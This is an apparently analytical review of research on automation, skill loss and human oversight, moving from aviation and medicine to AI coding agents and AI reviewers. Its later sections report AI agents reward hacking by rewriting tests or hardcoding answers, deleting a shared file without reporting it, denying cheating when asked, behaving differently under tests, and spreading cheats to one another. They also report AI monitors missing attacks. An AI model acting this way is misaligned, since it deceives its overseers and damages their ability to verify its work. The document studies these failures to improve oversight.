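Researchers call this last difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. People with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and those who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively working through the problem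 to passively receiving an answer.

The delay probably came from lost awareness, because people are unlikely to lose much skill in the short time a laboratory experiment lasts. The result also concerns speed, and a delay of a few seconds can kill a pilot but matters little to someone reviewing a report.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a follow-up study with 30 people, found that operators recovered less well from a failure when the automation had been carrying out the task for them. The meta-analysis by Wickens and his colleagues instead found the greatest harm when machines began to choose the action. Both results support keeping people involved, but they differ on which part of the work people most need to keep.

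### Sixteen pilots without their flight computer

Testing for lost skill requires people who have worked with automation for years. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) recruited 16 Boeing 747-400 airline pilots. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each spent about five hours in a full simulator, with a second pilot who did routine chores but offered no advice.

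The researchers turned off the autopilot, then the flight director as well. The pilots mostly coped, and with both off they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses during the arrival. Many of their speed errors occurred with some automation still on. When they broke off a landing, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but in only 2 of 32 without them.

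The researchers then had the pilots navigate without the flight computer, using radio beacons on the ground as earlier crews had done.

| Navigation task | Pilots who got it wrong, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Stop descending at the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 |
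| Fly the published heading afterward | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error. Nearly all the pilots could still tune the old equipment and reach the beacon, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were, consulting the chart and working out the next step, which the flight computer normally does for them.

Casner and colleagues also disabled the warnings that identify failed instruments, then made three instrument systems fail. In all but one case the pilots said aloud that something was wrong. But when the altimeter began to lag, only 69 percent compared it with the other altimeters, and 75 percent strayed from their assigned altitude. In the third failure, every airspeed reading was wrong, much as on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

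About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more trouble with the false airspeeds. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow the flight computer's work may keep their navigation skills, while those who "set it and forget it" lose them. That is plausible, but some pilots may also be less attentive in general, both in the simulator and at work.

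### Accuracy and recent landings

Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found a clearer weakness in hand-flying when they tested 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline for *Flying the Needles* (2016). Short-haul pilots land several times more often than long-haul pilots, so the researchers could compare recent practice with experience.

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flight hours | Average landings in the past 30 days |
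|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Each pilot flew a ten-minute simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind, light rain and low cloud. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, so the pilot had to follow two radio beams to the runway, one for direction and one for the angle of descent. The researchers measured how far the aircraft strayed from the beams.

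Long-haul pilots strayed further than short-haul pilots, and this distinction predicted accuracy better than total flight hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school. A long-haul captain with 15,000 hours had four times the experience of a short-haul first officer, but the extra hours did not make up for a lack of recent landings.

According to the paper's subtitle, automation erodes these skills, but the comparison can't show that much. Both fleets had autopilots, and long-haul crews would still land less often without any automation because their flights are longer. The study is good evidence that recent practice matters, but weaker evidence that automation caused the lack of practice.

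The two groups also flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and the larger A340. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) acknowledges that this could explain part of the difference, although Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike. The paper's second analysis suggests that flying style may also matter. Long-haul pilots more often held a steady error to one side of the beam, while short-haul pilots tended to keep correcting. The researchers had told everyone to fly as accurately as possible, but a pilot who accepts a small, stable error may be saving effort rather than lacking skill.

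### Why the two studies disagree

Casner's pilots seemed to have kept their hand-flying skills, while Haslbeck's long-haul pilots seemed to have lost some of theirs. Much of this disagreement comes from how the researchers measured errors. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when it was large enough to matter in operation, such as 300 feet of altitude or a needle at the end of its scale. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured every deviation. A pilot could fly noticeably less smoothly than before and still pass nearly all of Casner's tests. The effect of differences in practice would also have been hard to detect among Casner's 16 pilots.

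Haslbeck and Hoermann did not test navigation or diagnosis, so their results do not contradict Casner's main finding that thinking skills had suffered more. But navigation may have looked weaker because the pilots never practiced it, rather than because thinking skills fade faster. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to stay sharp, while none ever practiced with the radio beacons. The pilots' steady flying without a flight director is some evidence against this explanation, because only two of them ever practiced that.

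Neither study shows that any individual pilot got worse, because each pilot took the test only once, after years of flying with automation. Some might always have been poor at diagnosing faulty instruments. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that did measure forgetting, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. People retained control skills well if they had learned them thoroughly, but their memory for procedures deteriorated significantly. This supports Casner's conclusion, although four months without flying is very different from years of flying with an autopilot.

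Thinking skills matter most for checking a machine's work. A pilot can tell that the flight computer is heading for the wrong place by knowing where the aircraft should be, but not by holding it steady.

### Practice by encouragement

Regulators responded by asking airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert to airlines, reported an increase in manual handling errors and recommended hand-flying in training and on ordinary flights when the workload was low. Airlines had been free to set their own policies, which EASA (2013), the European Union's aviation safety agency, described as ranging from requiring automation for everything except takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible.

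The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) described a firmer measure, six manual exercises added to the training that airlines must provide. They included stall recovery and flying with unreliable airspeed readings, two of the skills the Air France crew had needed. For ordinary flights, the FAA still only encouraged practice, saying that pilots should sometimes fly a whole departure or arrival by hand when the captain judged conditions suitable. It told airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they had scientific evidence for the number.

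The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) states that every pilot should be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand, and asks airlines to identify suitable opportunities for pilots to fly manually. The FAA lists the document as active, but it is not binding.

US airline pilots do have to meet one practice quota: at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days. The long-haul pilots in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study, who flew under European rules, averaged between two and four landings a month. They would have comfortably met the US minimum, yet they flew less accurately than their short-haul colleagues.

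It is unclear whether the 2013 alert changed how often pilots flew by hand or improved their skill at it, because the regulator did not collect the necessary data. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2016 audit by the US Transportation Department's Inspector General, which found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

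The indirect evidence is mixed. Haslbeck's results suggest that practice keeps hand-flying accurate, and in the laboratory ten minutes of manual control made people better at monitoring. But in Casner's study, pilots who had practiced with puzzling instruments in training handled the instrument failures no better than those who had not. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures. Bainbridge had already pointed out that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, and she recommended teaching general strategies for finding out what is wrong.

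American nuclear regulators require more. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to it. Operators also take an operating test every year and regularly practice handling abnormal events. The annual test is the most useful of these requirements for judging whether skills have eroded, because it measures whether operators can still do the job, which logged hours cannot show.

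### Colonoscopies before and after AI

A study of doctors comes closer to measuring how AI affects the ability to check. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centers performed without such a system after they had started using one.

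In the three months before AI was introduced, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 procedures they did without AI, a fall of about a fifth.

The study was observational, and other things changed besides the doctors' skill. Gan and Gan point out that changes in effort or in the mix of patients could also have lowered the detection rate. Two figures make these explanations hard to dismiss. The centers did 1,382 procedures in the later period, including those with AI, nearly twice as many as before, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of procedures, which was below the original rate. Unless the AI was useless, either the doctors had lost a great deal of skill within three months or the later patients had fewer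 adenomas to find.

Three months is also a short time for experts to forget how to recognize a growth. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark one and looked less actively without it. That would be closer to complacency than to a lost skill, and probably quicker to reverse. In the meantime, a missed growth would be just as dangerous to the patient, whatever the reason the doctor missed it.

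### Learning a programming library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on whether using AI keeps people from learning a skill in the first place. Fifty-two programmers, most of them early in their careers, worked on two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Afterward, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI.

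The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the group without it. The AI group finished slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Scores differed most on the debugging questions, which tested whether people could recognize and explain errors in code. The trial is one of the few to measure the ability to find errors as well as the ability to do the task.

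The likely reason is that people without AI made more mistakes while they worked, and learned something about how the library behaves from each error message they had to resolve. The AI produced code that mostly ran, so its users had fewer errors to learn from.

People who handed the whole task to the assistant tended to score badly, while those who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions scored much better. The researchers did not assign these approaches, so the better learners may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Still, their scores show that people can learn the material while using AI.

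The quiz came directly after a short task, so the trial cannot show whether the gap would last, or whether the AI users would have caught up after a week with the library. It also cannot show whether a programmer with 20 years' experience would lose any skill. The assistant in the trial answered questions in a chat, while today's agents can do the whole job without the user reading a line of code. If people learn by fixing errors, they would probably learn less from working with an agent.

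### What a better checker does to the people behind it

If skills do fade, an organization has to decide how much to spend on keeping them. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan of the AI safety group Redwood Research built a mathematical model of that decision. Their example is a company whose staff review software changes with the help of an automated checker. The checker works well for a long time and then becomes unavailable, or the software changes so much that the checker no longer covers it. The company plans for people to take over the checking, and the researchers use the model to examine whether those people would still be able to do it.

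The model borrows its mathematics from signal detection theory, which describes how well someone can tell two things apart when the evidence is noisy. Here the task is to tell faulty work from sound work. The theory sums up a reviewer's ability in one number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), calculated from the share of errors caught and the share of sound work wrongly flagged. Counting the false alarms is essential, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. When the sources of evidence are independent, their contributions to the square of d′ add up:

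d′² = baseline + human skill + automated checker

The baseline is what people without special training can detect, which Gan and Gan set at 0.25. Reviewers with only this baseline ability would catch about 13 percent of errors if they wrongly flagged 5 percent of sound work.

More evidence of any kind helps, but each addition usually helps less than the last, and the main result follows from this. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25, the formula gives a detection rate of 47 percent from the checker and the baseline, and 59 percent after adding one unit of human skill. With a strong checker that contributes 16, the same unit of skill raises detection from 99.1 to 99.4 percent. Maintaining skill costs money, so a company with the strong checker has little reason to pay for it while the checker works.

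Gan and Gan then calculate what a company would do if it bore the full cost of every missed error and weighed that against the cost of practice and training. The table shows the result after the checker has worked for a long time.

| Automated checker | Human skill kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
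| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the model, the company with the strong checker gives its staff no routine practice. When the checker fails, they catch barely a fifth of the errors, and they need ten periods to rebuild their skill to near the others' level. The company foresees this loss of skill and accepts it.

The loss of skill may be worth accepting. Over a long period that includes interruptions, the company with the strong checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the company with the weak one. It does worse only during the interruptions, when it misses 41.3 percent against 23.0 percent. The strong checker is a good choice if errors are moderately harmful and arrive at a steady rate, but a poor one if a single error during an interruption could be disastrous, or if whatever breaks the checker also causes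 more errors.

For such cases the paper proposes a minimum standard, such as requiring that staff can always catch half of the errors without the checker. In the model, meeting this standard adds nothing to the costs of the companies with weak and medium checkers, because their staff already keep enough skill, but it adds about 15 percent to the costs of the company with the strong checker.

Retraining after the checker fails comes too late to meet such a standard. Suppose the job requires one unit of skill, people lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and new training first helps after four periods. Staff who start with one unit have 0.73 left by the fourth decision, so they need to start with 1 divided by 0.9³, or about 1.37 units. A company can also get through an interruption by delaying decisions, suspending the service or tolerating more false alarms. If the company with the strong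 checker lets its staff wrongly flag 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, the share of errors they catch at the start of the interruption rises from 21.5 percent to 51 percent.

The percentages are calculated from illustrative costs and rates of forgetting, so they are not predictions. The general result, that a better checker reduces the incentive to keep human skill, is firmer, but it depends mainly on the assumption that human skill can substitute for the checker. If experts are needed to interpret the checker's warnings, a better checker could make their skill more valuable. Another assumption is that people know when the checker has stopped working, whereas Skitka's students got no notice when their computer failed to flag an event.

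Despite these limits, the model describes a choice companies are already making. Anthropic, for example, has handed many of Claude Code's approvals to an automated check, which blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers refused. It makes sense to give the job to the better checker, but people who no longer review commands will get no practice at reviewing them.

### Skills that can safely lapse

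The best reply to Bainbridge is that checking may not need the skills that automation erodes. Few programmers today could write the machine code their computers run. They let a compiler produce it and judge the result by whether the program works. Accountants rarely add long columns by hand, but a good one notices when a total is ten times too large. If checking needs its own skills, people can practice those instead of the skills they no longer use.

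Bainbridge argued that a person cannot confirm in real time that a fast computer is following its rules, so she expected operators to judge only whether its decisions were acceptable. But she saw that if the computer makes the decisions because human judgment isn't good enough, the operator may have no sound basis for calling one acceptable.

Casner's results help separate the two kinds of skill. Pilots could safely lose the skill of tuning a radio beacon if the aircraft had another independent way to find its position, but they still needed to keep track of that position to notice when the flight computer had gone wrong. Similarly, catching the coding agent's failure to account for refunds took thinking of a test case with an obvious right answer, which required no great skill at writing code.

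Gan and Gan also argue that an organization can preserve the ability to check without keeping every task through which people learned it, as long as exercises teach the same skill. Medical training offers some support, since simulation with deliberate practice has outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills.

Two findings about programmers count against the reply, though neither is decisive. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners did, so the ability to program seems to help with checking. But advanced programmers may also be better at reading requirements. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people who wrote the code themselves were better at recognizing errors afterward, but nobody in the trial spent that time practicing error-finding instead.

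An experiment could compare the two directly by randomly assigning programming teams that use agents to one of three routines for a year. Some teams would write part of their code by hand each week, some would spend the same hours looking for errors planted in an agent's code, and some would do neither. Everyone would take a test without AI at the start and end of the year, on unfamiliar code with new planted errors. Gan and Gan propose a similar design, in which teams get an automated checker in random order and some also get extra training.

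A test for skill loss would have to combine results across many people. By one calculation, even 200 cases per person, half of them faulty, would be too few to detect an individual's loss of skill over one period. Researchers should also analyze newcomers separately from veterans, who already learned by doing the work.

If the teams that hunted for errors did as well on the final test as those that wrote code, employers could replace hand-coding with scheduled error-hunting. If only the veterans on the error-hunting teams did as well, experienced programmers could stop writing code by hand, but newcomers would still have to start by doing it. If the scores of the teams that did neither held steady, Bainbridge's third premise would be wrong for this kind of work, at least over a year.

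## Where do today's AI agents differ from the machines behind these findings?

Bainbridge wrote about operators who each ran one plant, and most of the later evidence also comes from people with one machine and a narrow job. The user of an AI agent may have had no training, may ask it for almost anything and can usually stop to read what it produced. Researchers disagree about how well the lessons of aviation apply to AI agents, given these differences.

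### The argument for borrowing from aviation

Sellen and Horvitz's *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* takes four warnings from Bainbridge and from aviation. People are poor at watching for rare events, have trouble taking over work they haven't been following, lose skills they don't use, and tend to accept a machine's output without question.

This argument is strong mainly because the warnings describe people, who stay the same when the machine changes. Sellen and Horvitz cite a classic study in which even highly motivated people found it hard to keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. The limit is probably similar whether the screen shows instrument readings or an agent's commands. Sellen and Horvitz also point out that crews have deferred to people as dangerously as to machines. At Tenerife in 1977, the junior crew of a KLM airliner were reluctant to challenge their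 captain, which contributed to the deadliest accident in aviation history. People may defer in a similar way to an agent that writes fluently and confidently.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the stronger claim that agents are harder to oversee than earlier software and that overseeing them makes people worse at it. The user wants the job finished but also has to check that it is done safely. That means inspecting the agent's plan, reasoning, tool use and results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. The user also works through fewer problems unaided and gradually loses the ability to judge the agent's answers.

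The evidence for that last step is the weakest part of their case. Mitchell and colleagues call some of it initial, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding does little to show that a reviewer will miss a deleted file.

### The argument that agents are too different

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections without saying who holds them. Named skeptics mostly doubt particular findings. For example, Pak considers it an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to generative AI, and Jamieson and Skraaning found no sign of it among licensed nuclear crews.

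Their doubts could support a serious case against the whole comparison. If a finding from students in a laboratory does not hold for reactor operators, who still work with gauges, alarms and procedures, it may not apply to an accountant who has an afternoon to check an agent's report. Unlike a pilot in a steep descent, the accountant can pause the agent, restore an earlier version of a file or have a second AI system check the first.

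A related objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions. This is a good answer for an agent that makes payments, but it is less convincing for one that drafts a report, because the user can judge the draft much as they would judge a search result.

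Sellen and Horvitz partly agree with the skeptics. They write that today's AI is more complex, more changeable and far more general than older automation, and that it can produce plausible but false output. They conclude that designers should draw on the aviation research as much as possible while rethinking their priorities. That advice is reasonable, but it doesn't identify which findings to rely on. That depends on which working condition has changed.

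### Users with no training and no checklist

Airline pilots train on a specific aircraft, follow written procedures and take regular tests, yet many of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied did not fully understand their automation. People who use an AI agent with no training will presumably understand less about its permission settings or the limits of its memory, so the findings on automation surprise should apply even more strongly to them.

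Inexperience with agents may at first make users less complacent. Riley's students quickly gave up on automation that failed, and a newcomer with no habit of relying on agents may likewise drop one after a bad error. This caution probably fades, since experienced users of Claude Code let it work without approval more often than new users do. Mitchell and colleagues note that even experts rely on AI too much when a task falls slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

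Open-ended work makes it harder to learn when to trust a machine. A pilot sees the same autopilot fly hundreds of similar approaches, but an agent's user may ask for a tax spreadsheet on Monday and a website on Tuesday. Success with one is little evidence of success with the other. Many of these tasks also have no single correct answer to check the output against. Both points strengthen Lee and See's observation that people can trust a system about the right amount overall and still misjudge it on particular tasks.

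People in Parasuraman's experiment caught far more faults when the software's reliability kept changing. Those faults were visible to anyone who looked at the gauges. An AI agent's reliability also varies, but that won't keep users alert if they can't tell its good work from its bad work.

### Time to think and files to restore

The crews of the *Vincennes* and Air France 447 had only minutes to act, while most people who use an agent for office work can take an hour. Of all the differences, this one most limits how well the findings on sudden takeovers apply to office work, because a slow decision about a finished document does little harm.

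Spare time helps only if people use it well. Dissanayake's participants missed most of the silent defects even though they did not face the time pressure of an approaching aircraft. Employers can also take that time away by asking for more output.

The advantage disappears when an agent does harm while it is still working. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing the results cannot prevent damaging or permanent errors, and that no test before release can cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. They conclude that someone has to supervise the agent while it works. A person supervising an agent that is deleting email faces the same takeover problem as the operators of the older machines.

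It is hard to measure how often the harm is permanent. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model sorted the reports by severity.

| Harm described | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| No real damage | 40.7% |
| Loss the user could recover from | 38.1% |
| Real cost to recover | 17.1% |
| Irreversible or critical | 3.4% |
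| No rating | 0.7% |

Nearly four in five reports describe little or no lasting harm, which is very different from the consequences of a missed warning in an aircraft. Nobody verified the reports, though, and they have two opposing biases. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a misnamed file, so the collection probably overrepresents serious cases. But people can't report errors they haven't noticed, so it may also leave out costly ones, such as an undetected mistake in a company's accounts.

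Users can also learn from mistakes that are easy to undo. A developer may see an agent fail several times a week and lose only a few minutes each time. Woods and Sarter's finding that misunderstandings can stay hidden for years therefore applies less to reversible work, at least for failures the user can see.

### Software that learns from approval

A flight computer follows fixed rules, so if a pilot learns that the autothrottle changes mode at 64 knots, that will still be true next year. Nobody can write a manual of such rules for a language model, because it learned its behavior from data, may respond differently to the same request, and can change with an update. The findings on surprise therefore apply even more strongly to language models, but the usual remedy of teaching crews the modes they had missed is less effective.

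Learned behavior also has an advantage. Many of the older failures happened because designers had left something out of the rules. The route planner at Delft, for example, never considered paths with two turns. A language model has no fixed list of options, so it can often handle a case that nobody planned for. The old findings about brittleness therefore apply less to agents, though users may find it harder to predict where an agent will fail.

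Mitchell and colleagues describe a further risk, which arises because developers often train models on people's ratings and may treat an approval as a sign of success. If a tired user approves a confident summary without reading the details, and that approval enters the training data, later versions will tend to produce more summaries that are easy to approve, which users will check even less carefully. This risk has no counterpart in the cockpit, because an autopilot did not change when a pilot failed to check it.

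They call this a potential feedback loop and do not report a measured case. Whether it happens also depends on how the developer uses the data. A company that trained only on approvals it had checked independently could avoid much of the problem. The possibility matters because one user's careless approval could worsen the agent that everybody else uses later.

### Twice the output from the same developers

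The nearest cockpit precedent for supervising many agents is the helicopter commander who directs several drones. Software companies are now trying this kind of supervision on a much larger scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study draws on records of 196,212 proposed code changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

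| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes that another person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. For every 100 changes in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, while the number with a written human comment rose more slowly, from about 39 to about 65.

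The old research on complacency only partly fits these reviewers. Its subjects had time to look at the gauges but looked elsewhere, while these reviewers would have run out of hours even if their attention had never slipped. He and colleagues also found that changes marked as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to acceptance than comparable changes, and drew slightly more comments, so reviewers were not simply approving them without scrutiny. Better displays or training would help such reviewers less than a good way of choosing which changes to read.

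The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise when a third of changes went without human review. If human reviewers had been catching many serious defects, some should have shown up as reversals. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught them, the AI-written code was better, or human review had never caught many. Even before the target, people had approved about half of all changes without writing a comment.

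This is evidence against a collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the remaining review was adequate. Someone has to notice a defect before reversing a change, and many defects are fixed later instead. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company was also an unusually favorable case because it had new code and unlimited AI budgets.

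In public software projects, review is least common for contributors with the strongest signs of automation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI software from 224 organizations. Another person reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such a trace, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. For the most automated group, called "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 percent. Their rate had been only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

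### Passing the check without doing the job

An autopilot can follow a wrong setting into a mountain, but it doesn't rig the altimeter to show a safe altitude. AI agents sometimes do something similar, called reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". For example, an agent told to make a failing test pass might rewrite the test, or write code that recognizes the test's inputs and returns the expected answers.

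The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 the rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 8.0 and 18.6 percent for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

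Gray Swan also counts some actions that go too far in pursuit of a goal. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so the exact figures are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The scenarios also contain opportunities to cheat that an ordinary task may lack. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself. These limitations could not plausibly explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent, so an organization may reduce cheating more by changing models than by asking its staff to look harder for it.

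Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports on cybersecurity tests of five leading models by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI used another AI system to find the cheating and treats the resulting rates as minimums because that system may have missed some cases.

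The findings on automation bias apply even more strongly to AI agents that cheat. A pump fails at the same rate whether or not its warning light works, so the light's past record is a fair guide to its future value. But an agent that cheats produces its bad work where the check is weak. The more often it passes a test by exploiting a gap, the weaker the evidence a pass provides, yet a user who relies on the test sees only a growing record of success.

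Testing becomes less dependable if an agent acts differently when its instructions look like a test. Researchers can study an autopilot in a simulator because it follows the same rules there as in the air. By contrast, Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, but engineers had written that rule and investigators could eventually find it. A language model may learn in training to act differently during tests without anyone intending it.

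UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) broadens this concern. The institute's pre-release tests suggest that several of the properties that let overseers catch an agent's misbehavior are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. If models cheat less when a task looks artificial, published cheating rates will understate how often they cheat in ordinary use, and nobody can correct those rates without evidence from that use.

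Using many agents adds another problem because cheating can spread among them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent cheated when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

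The effect also lasted into new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a fresh problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. The second figure is high because the setting made cheating attractive, so the rates in ordinary teams of agents may be much lower. The comparison still undermines the assumption, behind much of the older research, that one machine's fault does not make the next more likely to fail. That assumption holds for pumps, so an operator who checks a few learns roughly how the others are doing, but someone who checks a few agents could find them all honest while a cheat spreads through a group they haven't looked at.

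### When another AI does the checking

Cold War cockpits had automatic warnings, but nothing that could read a pilot's plan and criticize its reasoning. An AI system can review another agent's work at any hour and in nearly any volume. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the old limits on human attention still matter.

The case for replacing the human reviewer is strong for dangerous commands. At the rates in Anthropic's test, the automated check would miss about 110 of every 1,000 such commands, and the human testers would miss 864. If people reviewed everything the check allowed and caught their usual share, they would stop only 15 of those 110, and 95 would still get through. They would stop even fewer if they mostly refuse the obvious commands that the check already blocks.

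That catch rate may not hold for other kinds of harm. One AI monitor missed less than 1 percent of harmful actions in standard tests but up to 23 percent in harder ones (Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*). Efroni warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. A dangerous command is also easier to recognize than code that does the wrong thing for a particular customer.

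An AI reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots. Given the same vague request for pagination, a reviewer built on the same model could easily make the same wrong guess and approve the endless scrolling. A different model might help, but it would still lack any information the developer had not written down. People are most useful as reviewers when they have that information, even if they are worse at reading code.

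Catching an agent's cheat may not stop it from spreading either. In one of Vaid's experiments, 34 percent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, apparently because they could still see the rejected work. People review each other's mistakes partly so that colleagues will learn from them, but among agents this practice can spread the mistake. An organization could reduce this risk by removing rejected work from the shared record.

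Developers already use AI reviewers mostly as aids. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 percent of developers surveyed used AI to understand a change or guide their review. Between 39 and 46 percent used it to draft comments with a person involved, and 13 to 23 percent let it write comments on its own. A quarter used it to decide which changes deserved their attention, the kind of help overloaded reviewers most need.

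In the same survey, 89 percent said they checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. This is encouraging, but it protects only against mistaken comments. It can't reveal a defect that the AI never mentioned, and that kind of omission misled Skitka's students.

It is harder to establish whether people check less because an AI has already checked. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI review rose as human review fell, and late in the period the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically. But the amount of new code surged at the same time, which could have reduced human review by itself. Interviews in *Level Up!* suggest that growing volume leads teams to adopt AI review. The older experiments give good reason to expect people to check less carefully when an AI also reviews the code, but these two studies don't isolate that effect.

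People can also confirm what an AI reviewer finds. The US standards agency NIST used an AI tool to search records of agents' work for cheating, then had people check each reported case. This removes false alarms and lets a small staff cover a lot of material. NIST acknowledges that the tool may have missed cases, and people who read only what it flags won't find them.

Reading a few unflagged items does little to fix this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and the AI flags 50 changes, including 18 of the faulty ones. A person who reads 50 of the other 950 at random has only about a 10 percent chance of picking at least one of the two remaining faulty changes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors instead, which can show within days how many the AI and the people each miss. The planted errors would have to closely resemble real ones, since an AI reviewer might respond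 differently to anything that looked like a test.
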